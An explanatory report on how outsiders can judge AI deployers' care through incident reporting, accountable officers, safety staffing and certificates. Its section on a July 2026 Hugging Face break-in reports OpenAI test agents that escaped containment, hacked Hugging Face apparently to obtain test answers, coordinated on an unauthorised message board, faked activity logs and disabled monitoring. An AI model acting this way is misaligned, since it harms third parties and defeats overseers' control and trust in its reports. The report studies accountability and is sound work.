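The largest test of reporting rates concerns hospital care in general, not AI. England's National Health Service set up a national database of patient safety incidents in 2003, and regulators later used each hospital's reporting rate as a sign of how safe it was. *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?* (Howell, Burns and colleagues, 2015) examined whether this made sense, using 5,879,954 reports filed over about ten years by 148 hospital trusts, the bodies that run NHS hospitals. About 70% of the reports described incidents that did the patient no harm, and 0.9% involved severe harm or death. The trusts filed 66,931 reports between 2003 and 2005, and more than a million in a single year by 2013. Care can't have become sixteen times as dangerous, so nearly all of the growth must have come from more reporting.

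Howell and colleagues compared hospital trusts using the 399,751 reports from 2011. The correlation between a trust's reporting rate and its death rate, adjusted for how ill its patients were, was −0.01, which is effectively zero. Reporting rates were not significantly related to patient satisfaction or hospital size either. Trusts reported somewhat more if their staff said that the employer encouraged reporting (a correlation of 0.26) and somewhat less if staff said that it punished people involved in incidents (−0.18). Both links are weak, and the stronger one accounts for only about 7% of the variation in the trusts' rankings.

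The paper's tables do not support the statement in its summary that hospitals with more reports faced fewer legal claims. The correlation between reporting and claims per bed was −0.15, which could easily be chance. After adjustment for other characteristics, there was no clear link between claims and overall reporting, but hospitals with more claims per bed reported more harm. Howell and colleagues advise against using reporting rates to assess hospital safety. They also acknowledge that the death rate is a crude measure, so their results don't prove that reporting is unrelated to safety.

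In the United States, government inspectors have measured how much patient harm goes unreported in hospitals. They used medical records to identify harm to patients on Medicare, the federal insurance scheme mainly for people over 65, then asked the hospitals for the matching incident reports. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm*, which covered patients discharged in October 2008, found that hospitals had captured only 14% of the harmful events. Staff had not thought that 61% of the events were reportable, and had not reported the other 25% even though they usually reported events of that kind. AHRQ PSNet's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012) notes that staff had voluntarily reported none of the "never events", mistakes so serious that they should never happen.

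*Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, a follow-up by the HHS Office of Inspector General, found that hospitals had missed about half of the harm events among patients discharged ten years later. The follow-up also counted as captured the events that hospitals had caught through other surveillance systems, so the improvement may be smaller than it looks. It covered 266 harm events at 154 hospitals, and for another 16% of these it was unclear whether the hospital had captured them, according to Advisory Board's *Hospitals overlook almost half of patient harm events* (2025).

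The inspectors' method would work for AI too. An auditor or a large customer could pick AI-assisted cases at random, have a competent person look for errors, and check how many of those errors the deployer's incident log contains. If the reviewer finds 20 errors and three are in the log, the deployer is logging roughly 15% of errors. The sample is small, but it gives a rough estimate of the two terms in the formula that a count of reports leaves out.

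### What to look at instead

Most outsiders can't inspect a deployer's incident log, but they may be able to find out what kinds of incident the deployer reports. The share of *near misses*, errors that could have caused harm but did not, is a useful clue. Somebody tends to complain when an error causes harm, but near misses mostly go unnoticed unless staff look for them.

Suppose one in ten incidents at each invented deployer causes harm. A has 20 harmful incidents and reports 18 of them, so the other 126 of its 144 reports, or 88%, are near misses. B has 40 harmful incidents and reports 16 of them, so the other 8 of its 24 reports, or 33%, are near misses. The share of near misses ranks the two deployers correctly, which the raw count did not.

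A deployer can inflate this share by filing trivial reports, and the normal level differs between kinds of work. In the English data, pharmacies reported the most near misses. Howell and colleagues thought pharmacies might be excellent at reporting or might simply have more near misses. They did not test whether the share predicts safety, so the case for using it rests on reasoning.

How quickly a deployer discovers an incident depends on how well it monitors its system, and how quickly it then discloses the incident depends on its candour. If a customer, a victim or a journalist revealed the incident instead, the deployer either had not noticed it or had decided not to disclose it.

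A good report also names a cause, specifically enough for a reader to judge whether the fix addresses it. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) describes three possible sources of failure in AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by themselves. These are how the developer trained and designed the agent, the conditions and inputs it met, and errors in how it observed, understood, decided or acted. A deployer that writes only "the system made a mistake" covers the third source and omits the causes that it or its vendor could change.

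The best check on a fix is whether the same failure happens again. This is hard to fake, although an outsider may have to wait a year or more to find out.

### Cruise, Waymo and Tesla

Driverless cars provide the clearest cases, because crashes happen in public and regulators collect reports of them. Most robotaxi companies develop AI as well as deploy it.

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her too, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise staff knew about the dragging by the next day, when they met regulators. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate, found that the staff had intended to play a video of the whole event at these meetings but had not mentioned the dragging aloud. It also found that a bad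 internet connection had interrupted the video in some meetings. Cruise also left the dragging out of its written report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, and showed journalists a video that ended before the dragging began.

California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash, partly because the company had misrepresented the safety of its cars. NHTSA later imposed a $1.5 million penalty for the incomplete reports. In November 2024 Cruise admitted to the US Justice Department that it had filed a false report, and agreed to pay $500,000. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business a month later, citing the cost and growing competition.

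This crash would be a single entry in a table of crashes, and a human driver started it. Cruise's omission was more informative about the company than the crash itself. Quinn Emanuel blamed the omission on poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, which could also affect how a company handles other safety problems.

NHTSA has required companies to report crashes of automated cars since 2021, and publishes the reports as a downloadable file. Waymo has far more entries than Tesla's robotaxi service, which started in Austin in June 2025, but it also has far more cars on the road. The file doesn't include mileage, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from it alone. Waymo separately publishes its mileage, which reached 127 million miles without a human driver by September 2025, and crash data that outsiders can match to the federal file. Waymo also compares itself favourably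 with human drivers, using benchmarks that it chose.

Tesla has disclosed less than Waymo. The files that NHTSA published up to early 2026 included Waymo's crash descriptions, but Tesla had withheld its descriptions of robotaxi crashes as confidential business information. Readers could see that a Tesla had hit something, but not how it happened. Tesla has also been slow to report crashes. In August 2025 NHTSA opened an inquiry because Tesla had filed many reports about its driver-assistance software several months after the crash, when the rules allowed it days. Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection and said it had fixed it.

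Waymo does less well at keeping failures from recurring. In November 2025, Austin's school district complained that Waymo's cars had illegally passed stopped school buses 19 times since the start of the school year, and that at least five of these violations came after Waymo said it had updated its software to solve the problem. Waymo issued a recall the next month. The district found the violations with cameras on its buses. They would not have shown up in Waymo's crash data because they were not crashes. Good crash data therefore can't replace a search for complaints from people who deal with the system.

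### The break-in at Hugging Face

The fullest case from a frontier laboratory is from July 2026. AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, apparently looking for the test's answers. OpenAI was both the developer and the deployer, even though no customer was involved.

Hugging Face went public first, publishing *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, within days of detecting the intrusion and before it knew whose agents were responsible. The company named the weaknesses that had let the intruder in, listed the repairs, and admitted that it did not yet know whether customer data was affected. A detailed reconstruction followed on 27 July. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Hugging Face later publicly corrected its account, including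 how long the attack had lasted and what part other companies had played. These corrections are a good sign, because a company concerned only with its image would have little reason to draw attention to its mistakes.

OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that its models had carried out the attack. A week later it added that they had also used a small number of accounts on other online services. Fortune (2026) describes this update as seven bullet points, published alongside Hugging Face's 23-page report. OpenAI published its own technical report on 26 August, about six weeks after the break-in.

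The accounts differ on whether OpenAI detected the activity itself. OpenAI announced that its own security team had discovered it, but acknowledged that Hugging Face had already begun to contain the attack when the two companies made contact. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI claimed to have learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later. The difference matters to an outsider because a company that learns of an attack by its own agents from the victim was not monitoring them well.

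OpenAI also let in investigators from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, a research organisation. Three people worked at its offices over a total of six days, according to their report, which beSpacific reposted as *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an unauthorised message board. Mission Local reports that about 700 of these joined the attack and that agents faked parts of their own activity logs. The investigators said that, apart from the removals they noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

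However, OpenAI set the limits of the inquiry. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), OpenAI defined the period in scope as 7 to 13 July. Mission Local adds that the investigators could look back only as far as 26 June, although OpenAI acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem. Their report therefore provides good evidence of how the agents behaved, but little evidence of OpenAI's diligence.

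Outside researchers made an earlier incident public on 4 September, according to Reuters' *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (2026). In the spring, OpenAI agents had taken over a German website and turned it into a noticeboard for other agents. OpenAI had kept quiet about it for weeks, Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board*. According to Gizmodo, OpenAI responded that the industry had no standards for when to share such incidents, and that the company was working on a framework. No standard existed, but OpenAI had disclosed the July attack without one.

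California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The complaint alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped in the weeks before the attack, misled the public about its safeguards, and refused to give investigators details of all the incidents it knew about. It also states that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), OpenAI had publicly disclosed 27 of these cases, or about a third at most.

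No court has ruled on any of this, and the total of 80 does not show how serious the incidents were, so the undisclosed ones may have been trivial. OpenAI has also volunteered bad news since July, reporting in October that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. Even so, an outsider who had seen only the July announcement would have overestimated OpenAI's candour.

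Public incident databases would not have helped much. The OECD's *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026), an entry in an international monitor of AI incidents, classes the escapes as a "hazard" instead of an incident because no direct harm had yet occurred. The entry is an AI-generated summary of news coverage, so it can't contain much beyond what the company told journalists or what they found out themselves.

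### What organisations must report, and who can read it

Outsiders should be able to infer more from an organisation's silence when the law requires it to report incidents, because a silent organisation has then either had no reportable incident or broken the law. How much they can infer depends on what the law covers and who sees the reports.

| Rule | Who reports | Deadline | Who sees the reports |
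|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53, since January 2026 | Developers of frontier models | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | A state office; from 2027, an anonymised annual summary |
| New York, RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Frontier developers with annual revenue over $500 million | 72 hours | A state office |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems, in practice from December 2027 | Providers | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for the most widespread harms | National authorities |
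| US crash-reporting order, since 2021 | Makers and operators of automated cars | 5 days for serious crashes | NHTSA and the public, with some details withheld |

The July attack shows how narrow SB 53 is. A state official told a hearing in August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. O'Melveny lists the four kinds of critical safety incident that the law covers. Two of them, loss of control of a model and theft of or tampering with its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), count only if they lead to death or injury. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth, a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, looks closer to what happened. However, KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that the law excludes behaviour during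 the kind of safety evaluation that OpenAI was running.

Outsiders also can't find out whether a company has filed a report. SB 53 exempts the reports from public-records requests, according to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, and the annual summary will not name anyone. The chair of the state assembly's privacy committee said at the same hearing that it was unclear whether anybody was complying. For now, outsiders can learn hardly more from a laboratory's silence than they could before the law.

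The law may also make concealing an incident riskier, although its fines are small for a frontier laboratory. According to CalMatters (2025), it protects employees who assess the risk of critical safety incidents if they blow the whistle, and a company that breaks its own published safety framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation.

Even a clear duty to report does not guarantee reports. In the HHS Office of Inspector General's follow-up study, *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*, American hospitals had captured 94 harm events. Federal or state rules required them to report 15 of these to outside authorities, and they reported five. Fifteen is a very small sample, but the hospitals already knew about these events.

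The European rules come closest to covering ordinary deployers, because they require deployers to tell the AI system's provider about serious incidents. Companies that build the most capable general-purpose models have had a separate duty to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office since August 2025. Neither rule requires anyone to publish the individual reports.

A customer can get more information by contract. For example, a hospital group could require its AI vendor to report every serious error within a few days. A patient group or insurer could ask the hospital how many incidents and near misses it had last year, and what share of them staff found before a patient did. The hospital could answer in an afternoon if it keeps a log.

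### Does publishing incidents punish the honest?

OpenAI responded to the lawsuit by saying that California had singled it out over a challenge that every major laboratory has identified, according to Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*. It added that it had published a technical report, commissioned an independent one and notified the affected organisations. The complaint has some merit. In July, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers that had disclosed such escapes, and KQED cautioned that the others' silence did not mean they had had none. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens of incidents of agents misbehaving across all the major AI companies. If only companies that disclose incidents are sued, others will learn to keep quiet, just as the English hospitals where staff expected punishment filed fewer reports.

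Outsiders can avoid adding to the problem by treating a disclosed incident differently from an exposed one. As an invented example, suppose that 30% of careful deployers and 60% of careless ones have a serious incident each year. The careful ones disclose 80% of their incidents and the careless ones 20%, and others expose half of the incidents that deployers try to hide.

| What the outsider learns | Careful deployers | Careless deployers | Chance of care, starting from 50% |
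|---|---|---|---|
| The deployer disclosed an incident | 24% | 12% | 67% |
| Someone else exposed an incident | 3% | 24% | 11% |
| No incident is known | 73% | 64% | 53% |

On these figures, a deployer that discloses a serious incident is more likely to be careful than one with a clean record. The result depends on how reluctant careless deployers are to disclose. If they disclosed half of their incidents instead of a fifth, a self-disclosed incident would slightly lower the chance that the deployer is careful, to 44%. In general, disclosure is a good sign when the ratio of careful to careless deployers' disclosure rates is larger than the ratio of careless to careful deployers' incident rates.

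Disclosure should not excuse everything. A deployer that openly reports the same failure for the third time is candid, but it has not fixed the problem. Outsiders also should not give full credit for a disclosure made when exposure was already certain. Hugging Face had published its account of the attack five days before OpenAI acknowledged its part, and by then had called in forensic specialists and told the police, so OpenAI could not have counted on staying anonymous.

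Regulators can reduce the disadvantage of being honest by requiring every company to report failures, so that no company stands out for doing so. They can also protect the people who report. American pilots who report their own unintentional mistakes to a confidential NASA-run system within ten days can usually avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator. The protection does not cover accidents or crimes, so pilots can be open about near misses without escaping responsibility for serious harm.

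## Named experts, accountable officers and safety staffing

Somebody has to read the monitoring reports, investigate incidents and decide whether to switch a system off. Many deployers name a person for this work, such as a head of responsible AI or a chief AI officer. Publishing a name is easy, so an outsider needs to find out whether that person has the authority and resources to do the work. Nobody seems to have studied whether AI deployers with such an officer cause less harm than those without one. The best evidence comes from banks and hospitals.

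### Four things to check

A deployer may be able to name an expert or accountable officer and show that this person has relevant competence, the authority to stop a deployment, and enough people and money to do the job. Each of these needs separate proof.

A web page is enough to confirm that an organisation has named an accountable officer. The officer's other duties are worth checking, because someone who also runs AI sales has a reason not to find problems. Even a name alone is of some use, because it gives outsiders someone to question.

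Published work, earlier jobs and professional registers can show a named expert's competence. England's DCB0160 standard, which hospitals follow when preparing safety cases, requires a named clinical safety officer who is a registered clinician, and anyone can look up a doctor or nurse on the public registers. An expert's knowledge also has to fit the AI's use. A machine-learning researcher may know little about sepsis, and an employer using AI to assess CVs needs expertise in both statistics and discrimination law, which may take two people.

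The best evidence of an officer's authority is a decision they reversed, such as a launch they delayed, with a date and a reason. Minutes or a change log could confirm it. An officer who reports to the executive in charge of the launch is easy to overrule quietly. An officer who has not stopped or changed anything in several years may have been lucky with the systems, but more likely nobody listens to them.

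To assess safety staffing and funding, an outsider can ask for the team's size and budget, or read its job adverts. Adverts are often more accurate than a page on responsible AI, because candidates will soon discover whether the description was true. They may give the reporting line, the seniority of the post and the actual duties, but they don't show whether anybody took the job.

A careless deployer can name an accountable officer for free and hire a competent one for a salary. Real authority is harder to fake, because an officer who has it will sometimes use it.

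### Risk officers in American banks

Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied 72 listed US bank holding companies, which held 78% of the American banking system's assets at the end of 2007. They used the banks' filings for 1994 to 2009 to record six facts about each bank in each year. Four were about the chief risk officer: whether the bank had one, whether the officer ranked as an executive, whether the officer was among the bank's five best-paid people, and how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's. The other two were about the board committee that oversaw risk: whether any independent member had experience in finance, and whether the committee met more often than average. They then combined the six statistically into one index.

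In 1994, 40% of the banks had a chief risk officer. By 2008, the worst year of the financial crisis, all of them did, so outsiders could not tell the banks apart by whether they had one. They could still compare the officer's standing, since even in 2009 the officer was among the five best-paid people at only 43.5% of the banks.

The main outcome was *tail risk*, the average fall in a bank's share price on the worst 5% of trading days in a year. Banks that scored one standard deviation higher on the index before the crisis had about 11% lower tail risk in 2007 and 2008, and fewer bad loans. From 1995 to 2010, the reduction in tail risk was between 5% and 13%, depending on the method. This is a modest difference, which would lower the average bank's loss on its worst days from 4.7% to between about 4.1% and 4.4%.

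Differences in size can hide the link between the index and tail risk. Large banks had stronger risk officers, but the very largest also took more risk. Over the full period, the simple correlation was not statistically significant, and the link became clear only after Ellul and Yerramilli adjusted for size and other characteristics. An outsider should therefore compare a deployer's officer with those at organisations of similar size.

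Careful banks may both hire strong risk officers and take fewer risks, without the officers making any difference. Ellul and Yerramilli found some support for this. The banks that suffered most in the 1998 Russian financial crisis had weaker risk management over the next decade, and they did not strengthen it more than other banks. To isolate the effect of risk management, Ellul and Yerramilli compared each bank with itself over time. They also predicted each bank's risk-management score from how much similar-sized banks had improved theirs after 1998. Stronger risk management was linked to lower risk in both tests, but they still thought the two explanations were very hard to separate.

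This problem matters less to an outsider than to a regulator. If careful banks tend to hire powerful risk officers, an outsider can treat the presence of such an officer as a sign of a careful bank, even if the officer achieves nothing. A regulator who orders every bank to appoint one needs the officers to make banks more careful. Once every bank has complied, the appointment no longer helps outsiders tell which banks are careful.

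Ellul and Yerramilli also split the index into the officer's relative pay and the quality of the board's oversight. During the crisis, higher profits were associated mainly with the officer's pay, while lower tail risk and fewer bad loans were associated mainly with the board's oversight. This is a reason to ask which board members the officer reports to and whether any of them understands the subject.

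### Hospital boards and security officers

Studies of hospital boards come closer to measuring harm to people, although they concern quality of care in general, not AI. *The role of hospital managers in quality and patient safety*, a review, describes a 2009 survey by Jiang and colleagues of 490 US hospitals. Hospitals whose board had a quality committee scored 83.8% on measures of recommended care, against 80.2% for the others. They also did better on a composite measure of deaths, adjusted for patients' risk (6.2 against 7.9; lower is better).

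The gap was wider for the simpler practice of putting quality on the agenda of board meetings. Hospitals whose boards did this scored 83.2% and 6.5, against 78.5% and 8.6 for the others. But hospitals whose boards received reports on corrective action after harmful events did no better than the rest.

A committee may have no experts on it, so studies of doctors and nurses in leadership are more relevant to competence. *Clinical leadership and hospital performance* found that all but one of the studies it reviewed linked clinicians in leadership roles to better care. The later review *Do health-care institutions perform better under leaders with medical or non-medical backgrounds?* had more mixed results. Most of its studies also found better care, but one found no difference in deaths, patient experience or income, and another found better care but weaker finances.

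*Hospital Board and Management Practices are Strongly Related to Hospital Performance* (Tsai, Jha and colleagues, 2015) examined the link between hospital boards and management. Hospitals whose boards scored above the median had a management score of 2.98, against 2.70 for the rest, according to Relias Media. A board score one standard deviation higher was associated with a management score about 0.3 standard deviations higher. Healthcare Finance News pointed out that the analysis could not show whether good boards improve managers or good managers improve boards. *Understanding corporate governance of healthcare quality*, a study of eight Australian hospitals, reports that earlier research had generally found a small link between boards' involvement and quality.

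Research on computer security is also hard to interpret because it usually counts the breaches that companies report. *The Association between Top Management Involvement and Compensation and Information Security Breaches* (Kwon, Ulmer and Wang, 2013) found that companies with an IT executive in the top management team were less likely to report a breach. *The Relationship between Board-Level Technology Committees and Reported Security Breaches* (Higgs, Pinsker and colleagues, 2016) found that companies whose boards had a technology committee were more likely to report one, mainly when the committee was new. A company may set up a committee because it has just had a breach, or a new committee may find breaches that nobody had looked for. A deployer's incident reports may likewise rise after it appoints an AI safety lead. Neither study isolates the effect of a chief information security officer.

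### Officers who answer personally

A named officer is a stronger signal if the officer has something to lose. Under the UK's Senior Managers Regime, which has applied to banks since March 2016, each bank files a written statement of every senior manager's responsibilities with the regulators. If the bank breaks a rule in a manager's area, the regulators can fine or ban that manager, provided they can show that the manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent it.

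Suppose a ban would cost a risk officer £2 million in future earnings, and the chance of a ban is 1% a year at a careful bank and 10% at a careless one. The expected cost to the officer is then £20,000 a year at the careful bank and £200,000 at the careless one. A candidate who can tell the banks apart will want an extra £180,000 a year to join the careless one, or the power to fix its problems. The appointment therefore costs the careless bank more, as Spence's theory of signalling requires. The signal works only if candidates can see more than outsiders can and believe that regulators will act.

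The regulators have rarely acted. The case closest to AI deployment concerns TSB, a British bank whose move to a new computer system in 2018 left many customers unable to use their accounts. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks, fined TSB's former chief information officer £81,620 for not making sure that the bank obtained enough assurance of its supplier's readiness. A hospital that accepts its AI vendor's word takes a similar risk, but its AI lead faces no equivalent regime.

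There is little evidence on whether the regime makes banks safer. In the authority's 2020 evaluation, most of the firms it surveyed thought the regime had improved behaviour. But those firms were answering their own regulator, and there were no similar British banks outside the regime to compare them with.

US federal agencies have a weaker version of the idea. Since 2024 the White House budget office has required them to name a chief AI officer, and it kept the requirement when it rewrote the rules in April 2025. Many agencies gave the title to their existing chief information officer or chief data officer, so the title alone is weak evidence of care. But the officer does have the power to waive the minimum safeguards, such as testing before launch, that an agency must apply to AI it classes as high-impact. The officer must give written reasons for a waiver, and the agency must publish a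 summary of the waivers, so outsiders can see some of the officer's decisions. This is rarely possible in a private company. Unlike a British bank manager, though, the officer faces no special personal penalty for a bad decision.

### Who can stop a release at an AI laboratory

Frontier laboratories disclose more than most deployers do about who holds authority. The *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, summarises what five of these laboratories have published about who decides whether to release a model.

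| Company | Who decides | Who can overrule or check the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer | The board and an independent trust receive the decision, and must approve it in some cases |
| OpenAI | Company leadership, on the advice of a Safety Advisory Group | A board committee can reverse it |
| Meta | The Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk | The board oversees compliance, with no stated power over releases |
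| Google DeepMind | "The appropriate governance function", with no named role | No board committee named |
| xAI | Not stated | Nobody named |

OpenAI's leadership can reject its safety experts' advice. The index's review panel of seven outside experts recommended removing that power. Anthropic's board and trust must approve a decision that rests largely on the argument that competitors pose similar risks anyway. An outsider would want to know whether Meta's Chief AI Officer is also responsible for launching products on time.

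These documents describe formal powers, not how anyone has used them. A laboratory could strengthen the evidence by publishing how often its safety officers objected to a release and what happened next.

### What laboratories say about their safety teams

The Future of Life Institute sent nine AI companies a survey in April 2026. In one question, the institute asked them to list their technical safety teams, describe each team's work and give the approximate number of full-time researchers and engineers. It asked them to count each person only once and to separate immediate product safety from longer-term research.

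Five companies returned the survey, but only Z.ai, a Chinese developer, said how many safety staff it had. It reported "10+" technical staff in a safety centre that works on product safety, such as stopping users from bypassing a model's safeguards. OpenAI named two team leaders and listed eight areas of work, Anthropic described four teams, and Meta named its teams. The published answers to this question include none from Google DeepMind. An outsider therefore can't work out from the survey what share of any company's staff works on safety.

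The review panel found "no evidence of a meaningful safety team" at xAI. This does not prove that no team exists, because the panel relied mainly on public information and xAI did not return the survey. Still, xAI's failure to return the survey counts against it, because it must know how many safety staff it has, it had returned earlier editions, and several of its main competitors answered this one.

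Published research provides a second check. From 2023 to May 2026, the index counted 46 technical safety papers relevant to extreme risks from Anthropic, 40 from Google DeepMind, 28 from OpenAI, nine from Meta, four from Alibaba, and none from xAI, DeepSeek, Mistral or Z.ai. The zero for Z.ai shows the weakness of this measure, because a team that works on product safety may never write a paper. That team may matter more than the researchers to an outsider judging a laboratory as a deployer.

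### When safety staff leave

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to work out how to control AI systems much more capable than people, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. Its two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, were well known. Both left the company in May 2024, and OpenAI broke up the team and moved its members to other groups. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. An outsider who had checked only the team's names and competence would have rated it highly and missed the weakness in its resources.

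An organisation may continue safety work after disbanding the team that did it, as OpenAI's 2026 list of eight safety areas suggests. Outsiders can judge better by checking whether someone of similar standing took over and whether the group kept publishing.

One departure is weak evidence, because people leave for better pay or after ordinary quarrels. In January 2026 OpenAI fired an executive who had opposed a planned erotica feature in ChatGPT. The company said it fired her for sexual discrimination, an allegation she denied. Outsiders can't tell from this whether her objection played any part. Several people leaving the same safety team within a few months, and giving similar reasons, would be much stronger evidence.

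People who leave may also not be free to speak. In 2024, OpenAI's staff disputed contract terms that could have cost them their shares if they criticised the company. According to the Future of Life Institute, an arbitration ruling exposes a former Meta director who wrote a critical memoir to a fine of $50,000 for each breach of a non-disparagement agreement. Anthropic publicly gave up non-disparagement clauses in its severance agreements in July 2024. A departure without public criticism is reassuring only if the person was free to criticise, so an outsider should ask whether the organisation uses these clauses and whether they exempt safety concerns.

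### What a headcount misses

A deployer can report a larger safety team by changing whom it counts. Staff who moderate content, answer regulators' letters or write policy may count as "safety", even if some of them spend most of the week on other things. The survey's instruction to count each person once, by their main team, is worth copying. It also helps to ask how many safety staff test or monitor systems, and for how many hours.

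Outsiders can learn little from the number of safety staff unless they also know how much work those staff have. A hospital might have 40 AI tools and one full-time AI safety lead, who works 1,600 hours a year. That is an average of 40 hours a year for each tool. If checking one tool means re-reading 200 scans a month at five minutes each, it takes 200 hours a year, so the lead has time to check only eight tools. A clinic with one tool and a half-time lead would be far better staffed, with 800 hours a year for that tool.

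Small deployers can't always hire an expert, and shouldn't lose credit for that. A dental practice that uses AI to read X-rays might sensibly pay an outside specialist, or share one with other practices. The contract should give the specialist access to the error logs and set a schedule for checks. Somebody inside the practice must also understand the advice well enough to act on it, and have the power to switch the tool off. An outsider can ask for the specialist's latest report and an example of a change the practice made because of it. An expert employed by the vendor can explain the product but is a poor judge of whether the practice should keep it.

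### Five questions for a named expert

A short conversation can test all of this. No study has tested the following questions, but a figurehead would find them hard to answer in any detail:

1. What did you last stop, delay or change, and who disagreed with you? Someone with authority will usually have a recent example, and can leave out confidential details.
2. Which of your AI systems worries you most, and what does it get wrong? A competent person can describe the errors and roughly how often they happen. "None of them" is a bad answer.
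3. Who can overrule you, and when did they last do it? Being overruled now and then is normal. Not knowing who could do it suggests that the question has never come up.
4. What did you ask for in the last budget and not get? Almost everyone who does this work runs short of something, and the answer shows which checks the deployer goes without.
5. If a system started failing tonight, how would you find out, and who would switch it off? The expert should be able to name the alert, the person on call and the date when they last practised.

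The outsider should put the questions to the expert, without a press officer answering in the expert's place, and then ask for a document that confirms at least one answer.

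## Certificates and what they show

Few outsiders will get to question the person in charge of a deployer's AI. They are more likely to see a certification badge on the deployer's website or a standard named in a sales document, which lets them rely on someone else's inspection. Nobody seems to have tested whether certified AI deployers cause less harm than uncertified ones, so the evidence on certificates comes from websites, factories, chemical plants and hospitals.

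### From standard to certificate

A certificate is based on a standard, which is a written list of requirements. A *certification body* inspects an organisation against the standard and issues the certificate. The best-known publisher of standards, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), does not inspect organisations or issue certificates itself. An accreditation body, such as UKAS in Britain or ANAB in the United States, checks the certification body, partly by watching its auditors at work.

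Suppose an employer wants a certificate for the way it manages its CV tool. It first agrees a scope statement, which names the activities, sites and systems that the auditors will inspect. The auditors read the employer's procedures, then visit, interview staff and check a sample of records against those procedures. They record each shortfall as a "nonconformity", and the employer must deal with the serious ones before it gets the certificate. The certificate normally lasts three years. The auditors return at least once a year for a shorter surveillance visit, and reassess everything before the certificate expires. If the employer leaves a serious problem unfixed, the certification body can suspend or withdraw the certificate.

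The employer can propose a scope that leaves out its riskiest system. It also chooses and pays the certification body, which gives that body a reason to be lenient. An unaccredited firm can often issue certificates that look much the same.

### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is the main international standard for managing AI, and both developers and deployers can use it. It is a *management system standard*, so it prescribes how an organisation runs its processes, not how well its products must perform.

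The organisation must work out whom its AI affects and which systems the certificate will cover. Senior managers must adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities. The organisation then assesses the risks of its AI and, separately, the effects on individuals, groups and society. It chooses controls to deal with the risks and compares them with the 38 listed in the standard's annex. It records which controls it uses, and why it left out the others, in a *statement of applicability*. After that it must monitor its performance, audit itself, report the results to senior managers and correct what went wrong.

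Some of the 38 controls concern testing and monitoring, but the organisation sets its own criteria for an acceptable result. In principle, a hospital could hold the certificate while its AI scan reader missed a third of tumours, if it had measured the misses, judged them acceptable and recorded why. An outsider can learn more from the statement of applicability, which every certified deployer must have, than from the certificate.

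Many of the best-known certificate holders are AI developers. Anthropic, for example, announced its certificate in January 2025. The certificate covers how Anthropic manages its own work, so a hospital that uses Anthropic's model can't use it as evidence that the hospital deploys AI carefully.

### What a SOC 2 report is

Buyers of software in the United States more often receive a SOC 2 report. An accounting firm writes it under the rules of the AICPA, the American accountants' professional body. The report gives the firm's opinion on a company's *controls*, the procedures that are supposed to keep the company's systems and data safe. Journal of Accountancy, the AICPA's magazine, stresses that a SOC 2 report is not a certification.

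Every SOC 2 report covers security, and the company can add any of availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. The report contains the accountant's opinion, a signed statement by the company's management and the company's description of its own system. It also lists the controls, and the more thorough kind of report includes the accountant's tests of each control and their results.

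A Type I report covers the design of the controls on a single date. A Type II report also covers whether they worked over a period, usually between three months and a year. For example, a company may have a rule that staff who leave must lose their passwords within a day. For a Type I report, the accountant checks that the company has a sensible procedure for doing this. For a Type II report, the accountant also picks some people who left during the period and checks when their passwords stopped working. A Type I report is therefore not much stronger evidence than a written policy, but a careless company would find it hard to get an honest Type II report.

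Neither type covers whether an AI system gives good answers. Processing integrity comes closest because it covers whether a system processes data completely and accurately, but a company can leave it out. The AICPA has proposed changes to the criteria, according to Journal of Accountancy.

### Schemes for AI in healthcare

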